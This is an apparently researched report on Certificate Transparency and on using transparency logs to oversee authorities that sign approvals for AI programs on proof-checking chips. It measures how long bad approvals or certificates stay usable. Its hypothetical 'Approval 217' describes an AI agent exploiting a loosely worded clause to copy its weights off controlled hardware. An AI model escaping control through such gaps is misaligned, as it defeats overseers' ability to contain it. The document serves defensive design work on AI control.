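# Detection delay in transparency logs: deterring and preventing bad approvals of AI systems

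## Signing authorities, public logs and the life of a bad approval

A transparency log is a public record of what an authority has signed. Its operator can add entries, but outsiders can detect if one is changed or removed. The best-known logs cover the web. When a browser opens a secure connection, the site presents a certificate, which is a short statement about who controls a web address, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority (CA). CAs sometimes sign certificates they should not, by mistake or on purpose. This is called misissuance. Certificate Transparency (CT), which three Google engineers specified in 2013, puts certificates into public logs so that the owners of web addresses can find any they did not request.

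Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would create a signing authority with much more at stake. Chips or other machines would run an AI program only under an approval, which is a signed statement that a given program, or any program meeting a given safety specification, may run on them. A single wrong signature could permit dangerous behaviour on every device that trusts the authority. A public log would show the bad approval to anyone who looked, but it would not stop the authority from issuing it or anyone from using it before somebody looked. The harm it could do therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to find and withdraw.

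### Hardware that checks a proof

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents the idea in its purest form. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro runs Beneficial AI Research, a safety organisation. They start from the fact that a mathematical proof can be checked quickly and mechanically even if it was enormously hard to find. One checker they cite takes about 300 lines of Python. So people who cannot trust an AI system, or follow its reasoning, can still demand a proof from it and have a simple machine check the proof.

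In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, someone writes a formal specification, which states mathematically what a program must or must not do. A developer, probably with AI doing most of the work, supplies a program and a proof that it meets the specification. The device checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof holds. They call secure hardware that guards an action in this way a "provable contract", and they want such contracts on drones, DNA synthesisers and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI. "Provable meta-contracts" would set rules for creating and changing other contracts, such as a voting procedure. The hardware would make violations physically impossible, so compliance would not depend on "fear of sanctions from a court".

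Something similar already works in software. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the Airlock, a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools and requires a proof before each action. In the paper's running example, an agent arranging a family's trip has access to a passport. A message arrives, supposedly from the visa office, asking the agent to send the passport to a strange address. When the agent tries to send it, the Airlock blocks the call without needing to detect the fraud, because no proof exists that the address belongs to the approved consulate.

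But this protection depends on the list of approved recipients being correct. If the contract had listed the fraudster's address, the same call would have gone through with a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcing a contract's clauses cannot repair an agreement "that says the wrong thing".

### Who decides which specifications count

A proof shows only that a program satisfies a specification, and every program provably satisfies a specification with no requirements. A proof-checking device therefore needs a way to tell which specifications to enforce, and the obvious way is a digital signature. The device stores a public key, which anyone may know, and accepts only specifications signed with the matching private key. Whoever holds the private key is the signing authority. If someone signs a bad specification with a stolen key, or the holder signs one after taking a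 bribe or misreading a clause, the device will enforce it as strictly as a good one.

Tegmark and Omohundro say little about who would sign approvals. They name no certifier and propose no public record of what a certifier has approved. Safety standards would be "agreed upon by society", and they compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration, except that enforcement would be automatic. In one sketch, a regulatory agency issues digital tokens to a "safety-approved project", whose chips stop when the tokens run out. They worry about regulatory capture, and about a technology company taking over its national government. In a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro goes slightly further and suggests that organisations like NIST, the US standards agency, could write the contracts that deal with security and correctness.

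A meta-contract could require a vote or several signatures before any specification takes effect. This helps, but the same question then applies to who wrote the meta-contract and who holds the votes, because some group of people always holds the keys at the top level.

The most detailed public work on signing authorities concerns a different device. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules on it. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set the rules. The third part of the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers a version in which a few major states must all sign any new set of rules. Because chips lock down if their rules expire without being replaced, any one state could disable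 everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, the paper suggests letting a single state, or some fraction of them, extend the old rules.

That cure opens a hole. Suppose new evidence of danger leads all the states to sign stricter rules. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old rules as well, and carries on under those in some of its own data centres. The chips there "would have no way of knowing" that the stricter rules exist. Three remedies follow, each with a drawback:

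- Require more signatures for an extension, which gives a few states the power to hold the rest hostage again.
- Make chips report remotely which rules they are running, which does little about chips that a state claims to have lost in transit.
- Keep the signing keys inside hardware that numbers every signature, so that two conflicting ones cannot both exist in secret. The details need further research.

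The list does not include a public log, although one would fit. If chips accepted an extension only with evidence that it was in a public log, the secret signature would have to become public before it worked.

Requiring many signers is a good defense against a single corrupt signature but a weaker one against honest error. Five reviewers who read the same long specification can all miss the same flaw.

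### What exists and what is only proposed

The software half of the vision has progressed fastest. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI systems asked to write code and prove it correct succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old and surely too low now.

The hardware half has mostly not been built. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can already protect and attest to the code it runs when it works alone, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its resistance to a determined attacker as unclear. Flaws in the silicon are usually permanent, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, and fixing them could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. The proof-checking GPU and the authority that would sign its specifications are still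 proposals.

The closest published proposal for logging AI approvals is Saparning's *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026). An authority would score an AI system on five counts, such as risk and human control, for one use in one jurisdiction. If every score cleared its threshold, the authority would sign a certificate containing a fingerprint of the evidence behind the decision. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check the certificate by machine, and transparency logs would announce any revocation (withdrawal before the certificate expires). The paper is a blueprint, as Saparning labels it.

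Apple's Private Cloud Compute comes closest in practice to a log-based approval system for AI, though its purpose is privacy. It runs AI requests from phones and laptops on Apple's own servers. In the announcement that Willison (2024) quotes, Apple promises that a user's device will send data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public, append-only log. An AI approval system would also need devices that refuse to deal with unlogged software. But logging software doesn't establish whether it is trustworthy. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies the same technique to services that pass users' requests on to AI models, acknowledges that the check "rests on review rather than proof" and that a malicious author might still get something past the reviewers.

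### How a log works

CT is the model for nearly all of this. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), an experimental internet specification known as RFC 6962, describes its design. RFC 9162 has since formally replaced it. The central tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in CT. Changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

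The log arranges these fingerprints in a tree. Each entry gets its own hash. The log then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, joins the results in pairs and hashes those, and so on until one hash remains, the root. Writing H for the hash function and ∥ for "followed by":

- hash of an entry = H(0 ∥ entry)
- hash of a pair = H(1 ∥ left hash ∥ right hash)

The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair as an entry. The log periodically signs and publishes its current root. Because this 32-byte root depends on every entry below it, it commits the log to its entire contents.

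The operator shows that an entry is in the log by supplying an inclusion proof. In a log with four entries, a reader who holds the third hashes it herself, and the operator sends her two more hashes, one for the fourth entry and one for the pair formed by the first and second. She combines her hash with the fourth entry's, combines the result with the other pair's hash, and compares the final hash with the signed root. If they match, the entry is in the log. The number of hashes she needs grows very slowly with the size of the log, and for 80 million entries it is at most 27, which take up less than a kilobyte.

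A similar check shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has seven. The log sends her a single hash covering the three new entries. She combines it with her saved root and should get the new root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the result would not match. An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, but readers can catch this by comparing the roots they have received.

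Finding a bad entry requires a monitor, a person or service that reads the log and looks for things that should not be there. This takes more work than checking inclusion. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of log-based transparency, explains that the tree gives a short proof that the log only grows, but no short way to look up a particular certificate. The owner of a web address who wants to know about every certificate issued for it has to read every entry or rely on someone who does.

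### Preventing, detecting, deterring

Laurie and colleagues write that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue" but let the people affected find out about it. They leave how those people then respond "beyond the scope of this document".

Prevention makes a bad act impossible, as when the Airlock refuses to send the passport. Detection reveals the act but does not stop it. For example, a shop owner reads the log and finds a certificate for her site that she never requested. Deterrence works through a person's expectations, as when an official declines a bribe because she thinks someone will read the log entry and she will lose her post.

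A log detects bad approvals, but any deterrence has to come from whoever can dismiss the official or stop trusting the authority's key. Hicks likewise argues that news of a bad outcome does not prevent that outcome or the next one, and that accountability depends on mechanisms beyond the log. On this account, transparency should give people a reason to behave well when they are likely to have to answer for what it reveals.

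Relying on a log to deter bad approvals fits poorly with the promise of provable contracts. Omohundro wants to prevent harm in advance because assigning liability afterwards will not restrain very capable AI. Petrie and colleagues want enforcement in hardware for actors whom deterrence does not reach, such as terrorists indifferent to punishment or states strong enough to resist it. But if a log is the only check on the authority that signs the specifications, the system still depends on fear of sanctions, because the keyholder can choose to sign a bad specification that the program must then obey. Where a quorum of states holds the keys, some of the signers may be states strong enough to resist punishment.

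### One bad approval, from signature to refusal

A hypothetical case illustrates the delays. An authority approves specifications for AI agents running on proof-checking GPUs. Its rule is that no agent may send copies of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers outside the controlled hardware. Approval 217 covers a new specification that exempts "maintenance transfers", but a loose definition lets the agent decide which transfers count as maintenance. An agent can now copy itself to any server with a valid proof of compliance. The GPUs accept the proof whether the clause was a mistake or the result of a bribe.

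| Event | When | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Monday, 9 a.m. | |
| Published in the log | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | M = 1 day |
| Noticed and judged bad | Friday, 9 a.m. | N = 3 days |
| Blocked by devices | Friday of the next week, 9 a.m. | R = 7 days |

The exposure window, W, is the time during which the bad approval works. If devices accept an approval from the moment of signing, then

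W = M + N + R

which comes to 11 days here. M is the time from signature to publication. N runs until someone has both seen the entry and understood that it is bad, which for a long specification may be much later than the first glance. R runs until devices refuse the approval, and since devices do not all hear of a withdrawal at once, the slowest one that matters sets its length. Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval between compulsory updates. If chips learned of withdrawals only that way, R alone could last three months.

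The formula assumes that the approval reaches the log. Devices that never check the log would accept a secret approval for as long as it stayed secret. If they required an inclusion proof first, they would reject an unlogged approval, M would drop out of the formula, and the window would start at publication. An activation delay, a compulsory wait after publication, would start the window later still. Without that delay, Approval 217 would still have worked for eight days even if a monitor had read and understood it the instant it appeared, reducing N to zero.

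## From signature to publication: the 24-hour merge delay and its replacements

In the Approval 217 example, a day passed between signature and publication. That figure comes from the web, where for years browsers could accept a new certificate for up to 24 hours before it appeared in any log. CT's designers had planned to avoid this gap but accepted it for convenience, and engineers are now closing it.

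### How a certificate reaches a log

Suppose a shop owner wants a certificate for her site. Under the 2013 specification by Laurie and colleagues, this is what happens:

1. The CA checks that she controls the address and signs a precertificate. This has the same contents as the planned certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to a log, which immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT is the log's signed promise to add the entry to its tree within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay (MMD).
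3. The CA copies the SCT into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the shop owner.
4. She installs it. A customer's browser finds a valid SCT in the certificate and connects.
5. Some time later, the log adds the precertificate to its tree and publishes a new signed root. Monitors can now find it.

The certificate works from step 4, but nobody reading the log can see it until step 5. The CA is already committed, because signing a bad precertificate counts as misissuance even if the CA never signs the final certificate.

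In practice the CA collects SCTs from several logs. Chrome, Google's browser, requires them from at least two logs with different operators, and from three logs if the certificate lasts more than 180 days. Chrome rejects unlogged certificates but doesn't forbid CAs from issuing them. Some customers used to ask for unlogged certificates to keep an address private, but DigiCert, a large CA, set June 1, 2026 as the date it would start logging every new public certificate.

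Chrome also stops checking for SCTs if it has gone 70 days without an updated list of logs. This keeps old browsers from breaking when new logs replace the ones on their lists. If a proof-checking GPU followed the same rule, an owner with a secret approval could easily get around the check by keeping the chip offline for 70 days.

### Why browsers accept a promise

In the first design, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011), a site's owner had to send each new certificate to a log, wait for the next signed tree and collect an inclusion proof before using the certificate. Laurie and Langley expected this to add "a little latency".

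The latency depends on how often the log signs a new tree. In Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), security engineer Eric Rescorla calculates that with one tree a day, the average wait would be 12 hours and the longest a full day. CAs normally issue certificates in seconds. Rescorla thinks people might have tolerated this delay in a system built from scratch. But a day's wait would be an emergency for the owner of a live site who had let her certificate expire.

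By November 2012, Laurie and colleagues had replaced the proof with a promise to publish the certificate later. Langley gave the reason in notes for a talk that month: "we don't want to delay certificate issuance". He also acknowledged the drawback, describing the merge delay as the time during which a certificate can be used without being published.

The browser could not reliably fetch the proof itself, either. As Langley had explained a year earlier, a browser can only count on reaching the site it is visiting, because Wi-Fi login pages, proxies and firewalls often block everything else. All the evidence therefore had to arrive with the certificate. Laurie and colleagues had considered log signatures that expired quickly, so that a log could cancel a certificate by no longer signing for it. They reluctantly gave up the idea because server operators would have needed a fresh proof almost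 every day.

### When logs break the promise

A promise is weaker than a proof because the log's operator might break it. If a corrupt CA found two corrupt log operators, the operators could supply SCTs for a certificate and never publish it. Chrome would accept the certificate, and the owner of the address would have no way to find it. The publication delay, M, would then have no upper limit.

Chrome looks for such cases afterwards. According to Educated Guesswork, it checks a small sample of connections to see whether Google knows about the SCTs involved, unless the user has turned off Safe Browsing protection. An attacker who uses a secret certificate on only a few people will probably escape the sample, and one who controls the victim's network may be able to block Chrome's report.

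Honest operators also miss the deadline. The 2013 specification requires each log to have a maximum merge delay but doesn't set its length. Chrome's policy capped it at 24 hours for the older kind of log. Google watches for violations, and Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* asks operators to accept certificates from a special Google root to help it do so. Chrome can stop trusting a log that exceeds the limit.

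In October 2024, Sabre 2025h1, a log run by Sectigo, another large CA, exceeded the limit. Ayer (2024), in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*, cited an entry with an SCT from 11:51 UTC on October 20. The signed root covering it came at 15:48 the next day, almost 28 hours later. Ayer's monitor had first detected the problem about 18 hours before that message, when the delay was around 26 hours. Chrome's systems had also noticed it. Sectigo was recording the delay but had no effective alarm, and first learned of the problem from Ayer's email.

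Sectigo blocked new submissions about an hour after the email and cleared the backlog by October 23. By the end of the month the delay was back up to 13.5 hours. Sectigo blamed an overloaded database.

A certificate becomes public as soon as any one of its logs publishes it, so one slow log doesn't necessarily keep it hidden. Delay is a problem when all of its logs are slow, including when a CA chose them for that reason.

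### How long publication took in 2021

The best measurements of the delay are now five years old. For a week in June 2021, Korzhitskii, Nemec and Carlsson took certificates from some logs and submitted them to others, 108,000 times in all (*Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency*, 2022). They repeatedly checked when each log first published a signed root covering the new entry.

The median delay was 6.4 minutes, the shortest one second and the longest 13 hours. Most of the variation was between operators. Logs run by Let's Encrypt and TrustAsia took a few seconds, Google's took about a minute, and most of the rest took less than an hour. DigiCert's logs signed a new root every hour but took almost 13 hours to include an entry, so they must have signed about a dozen roots without it first.

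A typical certificate was probably published sooner than the median suggests, because the tests covered quiet logs as well as busy ones. Two of Google's logs were together growing faster than all the others combined, so most certificates were probably public within minutes. The 24-hour limit mattered mainly because a CA trying to hide something might get that long before the certificate became public.

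The same study also measured when one monitor, Censys, a company that collects data about the internet, picked up the entries. Censys usually had a copy soon after publication. For some of Google's logs, it had one before the study's own checks, which ran roughly every ten seconds, found the entry. For two Cloudflare logs, it lagged considerably. But these figures only measure when a certificate entered a database. They leave out the larger part of the noticing time, N, which is how long it takes for someone to look at the certificate and decide whether it should exist.

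### Logs that publish before they promise

In March 2024 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced Sunlight, a new kind of log developed with Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA. According to *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024), Sunlight collects incoming submissions and adds them to the tree once a second. It returns an SCT only after the entry is in the tree, and the CA waits about 700 milliseconds for it on average and 1.5 seconds at most.

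The entry is now in the log before the final certificate exists, because the CA needs the SCT to finish the certificate. The "little latency" that Laurie and Langley were willing to accept in 2011 turns out to be less than a second. The 12-hour wait followed from assuming one tree a day, but a log can build trees much faster.

Sunlight is one of the static logs, which monitors read as fixed files instead of querying a database, and this makes them much cheaper. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt's older logs cost nearly a million dollars a year and that readers regularly overloaded them. When operators respond by limiting read speeds, monitors fall behind, so slow logs can lengthen N as well as M.

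The main drawback is reliability, because each Sunlight log accepts submissions through a single machine. If that machine fails, CAs have to submit to other logs. Laurie, replying to the announcement, thought certificates might need SCTs from more logs to compensate. Valsorda disagreed, since a short outage doesn't affect SCTs that a log has already issued. Laurie still liked the design, partly as a step towards having browsers check inclusion proofs, which was "something I've always wanted".

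Browsers don't yet require proof that a certificate is in the log. The new signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) give the entry's position in the log, which makes a proof easier to fetch, but Chrome still accepts an SCT without one. A dishonest log operator could therefore invent a position and never publish the entry.

*Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) set the maximum merge delay for static logs at one minute. An engineer at Cloudflare asked why it wasn't zero. One reason was that other software might publish an entry slightly after assigning its position. Another was that new entries take time to spread through caches, so even a log with no merge delay may look a few seconds behind.

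At first Chrome also required every certificate to have at least one SCT from an older log, because the new software might fail under heavy use and some monitors couldn't read static logs yet. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this rule in November 2025, with mid-March 2026 as the earliest date CAs could safely rely on the change. Chrome no longer lists the requirement in its policy. Let's Encrypt was already retiring its older logs. McPherrin (2025), in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*, announced that they would stop taking new entries in December 2025, and *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt CT Log Changes* scheduled their shutdown for after the end of February 2026.

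Some logs of the older type remain, however. Chrome committed to accepting new logs of this type through at least 2026, and *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (DeBlasio, 2025) asked operators to keep offering them for at least the first half of 2027. Chrome's current rules let a certificate rely entirely on older logs, so a CA that wanted to delay discovery could still choose two of them. As long as browsers accept these logs, the worst-case delay remains a day.

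### Making the log entry the certificate

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, July 2026), a draft standard, proposes a further redesign that would bring back the proof. The CA would certify something by putting it in a log, rather than signing a certificate and then having it logged, as in CT.

Each CA runs its own log. When the shop owner asks for a certificate, the CA checks her request, adds an entry to the log and signs the new state of the tree. It then sends the update to independent organisations called cosigners, which check that the log has only grown and add their own signatures. Some cosigners, called mirrors, also keep a public copy of the log. The finished certificate contains the shop's details, an inclusion proof and the signatures, so the CA can't hand it over until the entry has been logged and cosigned.

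This makes it much harder to use a certificate in secret. If browsers require a mirror's signature, the CA has to show the entry to a mirror, where monitors can read it. If the CA withholds the entry, it gets no signature and browsers reject the certificate. Without a required mirror, a CA could still hide what an entry contains, but monitors would see that the entry was missing, and browsers could block its number. A CA could also show different versions of its log to different cosigners. Browsers might then accept certificates from both versions until monitors compared them and found the mismatch.

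The main reason for the redesign is the size of signatures meant to resist quantum computers. One standard scheme's signatures take 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the smallest in use today. With that scheme, a CA's signature and two SCTs would add more than 7,000 bytes to a certificate. Merkle Tree Certificates can avoid most of this. Browsers download recent tree hashes in the background, so a site can send an up-to-date browser a short proof with no signatures.

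Under the plan in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026), applications to join Chrome's tests were to open in July 2026, with support expected in Chrome 151. A test certificate with signatures needs at least two, one from the CA and one from a recognised mirror. Chrome expects most mirrors to stay within a few minutes of the CA's log. Ordinary users' browsers don't trust the test certificates. The production phase is due in 2027.

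Even then, as Benjamin and colleagues write, their transparency mechanisms "do not prevent a CA from issuing an unauthorized certificate". The mechanisms are meant to ensure that browsers accept a certificate only if monitors can see it.

### What faster publication changes

For Approval 217, cutting the publication delay from a day to a minute would shorten the exposure window only from 11 days to just over 10, because noticing and blocking the approval would still take ten days. Faster publication would matter more in a system that already did both quickly. If monitors caught a bad approval within an hour of publication and devices blocked it an hour later, a 24-hour merge delay would account for almost the whole window.

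Requiring proof of publication would also rule out secret approvals, such as the extension of old rules that Petrie and colleagues describe. An AI approval system could require this proof from the start. CT was designed to accept promises of publication because websites need certificates in seconds, but an authority that has spent weeks reviewing a specification can wait for an inclusion proof. The proof is small enough to send with the approval, so even a chip with no internet connection could check it. The chip would also need signatures from trusted mirrors, because otherwise a corrupt authority could build a private log and prove that the approval was in it.

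None of this ensures that anyone reads the log. Certificates that a Croatian CA wrongly issued for the internet address 1.1.1.1 were in public logs for months before anyone reported them in 2025. And without an activation delay, the agent in the example could start copying itself to outside servers while the first monitor was still downloading the entry.

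## From publication to notice: how long bad entries sit unread

Even if a log publishes a forged certificate for the shop owner's site within a minute, a monitor still has to download the entry, match it to her site and send her an alert. She then has to read the alert and realise that she never ordered the certificate. In the Approval 217 example, noticing took three days. On the web it has sometimes taken months, much longer than even a 24-hour merge delay.

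### Where a monitor loses time

A monitor has to download every entry even to watch for a single name. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the main logs grew by 7.8 million records, or 44 gigabytes, a day in the second half of 2018. A monitor that read only the smallest set of logs covering Chrome's certificates still had to download 28 gigabytes a day. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues) reports that the logs were taking in about 15 million records a day by 2022.

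Most shop owners can't process that much, so they rely on services that do it for many people at once. When a service falls behind, new entries wait in a queue. Li and colleagues report that crt.sh, a free search service that Sectigo maintains, had left some entries in its queue for several days and others for more than a year.

The monitor then has to extract the names from each certificate and index them. One certificate can cover dozens of sites, every subdomain of a site, or a numeric internet address. If the software misreads one of these, the certificate will be in the monitor's database but a search for the victim's name won't find it.

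Most of the matches are harmless, because sites renew their certificates regularly. A good monitor filters out the renewals it recognises and sends alerts about the rest, but it usually can't determine whether a certificate is rogue. That depends on what the customer knows, as Treitz (2026) points out in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*. The shop owner may have to ask her web designer whether he ordered the certificate, and a large company may have to ask several departments.

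### Ninety-nine days in public

The certificates that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued for 1.1.1.1 show how these delays add up. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses that address for a service that millions of devices use to look up the numeric addresses of websites. An attacker with one of the certificates could impersonate the service by intercepting a device's traffic, but only if the device trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not.

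Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives a timeline. Fina issued twelve of these certificates between February 2024 and August 2025. It told Cloudflare that they were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. Fina had already revoked nine of them before any outsider complained, five within 33 minutes of issue, but it kept making more. The one it issued on May 24, 2025 lasted longest (all times are UTC):

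| Stage | Start | End | Length | Multiple of a 24-hour merge delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports it | May 24, 22:56 | September 1, 05:23 | 99 days 6 hours | 99 |
| Public, but Cloudflare has not responded | September 1, 05:23 | September 3, 11:33 | 2 days 6 hours | 2.3 |
| Fina has been told, but has not revoked it | September 3, 12:16 | September 4, 06:13 | 18 hours | 0.75 |

The certificate went unreported for 97% of its 102 days. If the logs had taken the full 24 hours to publish it, that delay would have made up about 1% of the 102 days.

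The two days in the middle row began with the first public notice, a post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Almost a day later, someone reported the problem to Cloudflare through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but staff misfiled the report. They misfiled a second one the following night. The team picked up the problem from a message on a public mailing list, 30 hours after the first private report. Even with outsiders doing the monitoring for free, getting Cloudflare's attention took longer than a log is allowed to take to publish an entry.

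That same day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three still-valid certificates on a Mozilla mailing list. Other people then searched the records, which had been open to anyone for free, and within about a day they had found more of Fina's mistakes. These included a certificate for 2.2.2.2 (an address registered to Oracle) and several for addresses that exist only inside private networks. One of the people searching said a full list would take a while.

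Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, since it runs both a log and a monitoring service. It gives three reasons for its failure:

- Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for numeric addresses.
- It filtered its own alerts too little, and its staff couldn't keep up with them by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all of its domains.

Cloudflare also calls the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up addresses don't, so those programs could have accepted the certificates even if they had never been logged. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, though it concedes it couldn't have seen some kinds of interception.

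### Interceptions that came to light by accident

In 2023, someone used a logged certificate to intercept users' connections to jabber.ru, the largest Russian service using an open chat standard called XMPP. The service had moved its servers to Germany to avoid Russian surveillance. According to The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate*, its administrator received a notice in October that a certificate had expired, but found none on the server that had. The expired certificate was the interceptor's, who had forgotten to renew it.

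The interception may have lasted about six months, from April 18 to October 19, and investigators confirmed 90 days of it. Whoever ran it could read and alter messages and download users' stored history. The investigators suspect that a government ordered the hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode, to set it up. The interceptors' certificates were in the public logs, but no one discovered the interception through them. If the interceptors had renewed their certificates on time, the interception might have lasted much longer.

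The 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, is a useful baseline from before CT. That summer, an intruder took control of the company's servers. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the official investigation for the Dutch interior ministry, dates the first rogue certificate to July 10. DigiNotar had a daily test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When it resumed on July 19, it showed a mismatch. Staff revoked the rogue certificates they could find, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem.

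DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent certificate covering every google.com address because its serial number wasn't in the company's records, according to Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*. The intruder had created it on July 10, and on August 4 someone began using it on a massive scale to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran. On August 28, a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome, which had an extra built-in check for Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. By then it had reached about 300,000 internet addresses.

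The DigiNotar certificate came to public notice 49 days after issue, without any log. Logs existed in the other two cases, yet notice took 99 days for Fina and up to 184 for jabber.ru. We can't conclude from three notorious failures that logs slow detection. The DigiNotar attackers exposed themselves by using their certificate on hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom had a browser that could detect it, whereas nobody used Fina's certificates, as far as anyone knows. If DigiNotar's certificate had been in a log in 2011, and Google had been reading that log, Google could have raised the alarm more than three weeks before the mass interception began.

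A bad AI approval might never be detected this way. An agent copying itself under Approval 217 would trigger no warning, because every device would find its proof valid.

### What search services miss

A site owner who relies on a monitoring service also depends on it to find every certificate for the site. In October 2018, Li and colleagues tested this by asking five services for the unexpired certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites and of 5,000 less popular ones. No complete list existed to check the answers against, so they pooled everything the five returned.

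None of the services found every certificate. For the popular sites, Censys did best and still missed 12.6% of the pooled certificates, while Google's service missed 52.3%. The real gaps may have been larger, because a certificate that all five services missed would not have been in the pool. But the missing certificates were concentrated on certain sites. crt.sh missed 14.4% of the certificates, but its results were incomplete for only 104 of the 1,000 sites, so most owners would have seen every pooled certificate for their sites.

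Li and colleagues also ran a small test in which they did know which certificates should appear. They obtained 102 certificates for their own sites and waited for the services to list them. Four of the services listed all of them within eight hours, but Facebook's was still missing 21 after three or four weeks.

Sun and colleagues ran a longer test in early 2020, asking six services about the same 4,000 or so sites for 52 days and comparing the answers, which covered 964,050 certificates. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 8.26 million. During the trial, the share of certificates that a service should have had but failed to return at least once ranged from 8.4% to 65.7%. Many of these certificates turned up later, and at crt.sh, the best performer, all of them did.

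Nearly all of the late certificates appeared within two days at Google and SSLMate, about four at Facebook, six at crt.sh and 15 at Censys. Entrust never found most of them, and it took 34 days to return 99% of those it did find. Since logs usually published entries within minutes, Sun and colleagues conclude that monitors cause most of the delay in CT.

These figures describe the slowest entries, so they don't contradict Li and colleagues' small test, in which Censys had returned all 102 certificates within eight hours. But an owner worried about an attack has to care about the slow cases, particularly if an attacker can cause them.

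In some cases an attacker could hide a certificate from these searches. Sun and colleagues identified 14 likely flaws in the six services, several of which depended on how the certificate was written. Browsers ignore capital letters in web addresses, but Entrust's search didn't. An attacker could have requested a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which would work in a browser but never appear in a search for the usual spelling. Censys often failed to read certificates with very long lists of names. Google's service lost track of many certificates that lasted less than 91 days, which is worrying because certificate lifetimes are getting shorter.

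Fixing one flaw could also create another. Facebook's service dropped certificates when the results ran to several pages. After Sun and colleagues reported this, Facebook limited each search to the oldest 10,000 results, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates.

Most of these failures produced no error message. SSLMate's service did display one for most of the certificates it failed to return, so its users knew to try again. With the other services, a site owner who found nothing suspicious couldn't tell whether her site was safe or the search had failed. Sun and colleagues propose independent "watchers" that would regularly send the same queries to several monitors and compare the results.

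These measurements are at least six years old, and Google has since closed its search service. But Cloudflare had the same kind of flaw until 2025, as it failed to send alerts about numeric addresses.

### Too many alerts

A monitor that reports every entry can still fail if its users stop reading the alerts. Ayer, writing on agwa.name about a similar log for software packages, estimates that about 100% of the entries are legitimate. Users who got an alert for every entry would probably overlook the one that was an attack.

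A company with 1,000 sites, each renewing its certificate six times a year, would get 6,000 alerts a year, or about 16 a day, and might go for years without one that mattered. The problem will get worse, because CAs and browser makers have agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate to 47 days by 2029. Each site will then need at least eight certificates a year.

*Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, by Yang and Nakarikanti, describes how Cloudflare dealt with this in 2026. Cloudflare's monitoring service covers more than 650,000 customer domains. The company used to email customers about every certificate it obtained on their behalf. One customer turned the alerts off on all their sites, saying "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end".

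The obvious solution was to stop sending alerts about certificates that Cloudflare had ordered itself, but these were hard to recognize when they appeared in a log. A CA logs the precertificate before it delivers the finished certificate, so when Cloudflare's alerting system found the log entry, its ordering system did not yet have a certificate to compare it with. The engineers chose to compare public keys instead, because the key exists earlier. Cloudflare generates a new key pair for every certificate, and it now records a hash of the public key before ordering the certificate. When an entry appears in a log, the alerting system hashes the key in it and emails the customer only if that hash is not already on record.

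An outsider gains nothing by copying one of the recorded keys into a forged certificate, because the certificate is useless without the matching private key, which only Cloudflare has. However, any filter of this kind relies on some record of what is normal, so this one would hide a bad certificate that an intruder or a dishonest employee ordered through Cloudflare's own system.

### Owners who were watching

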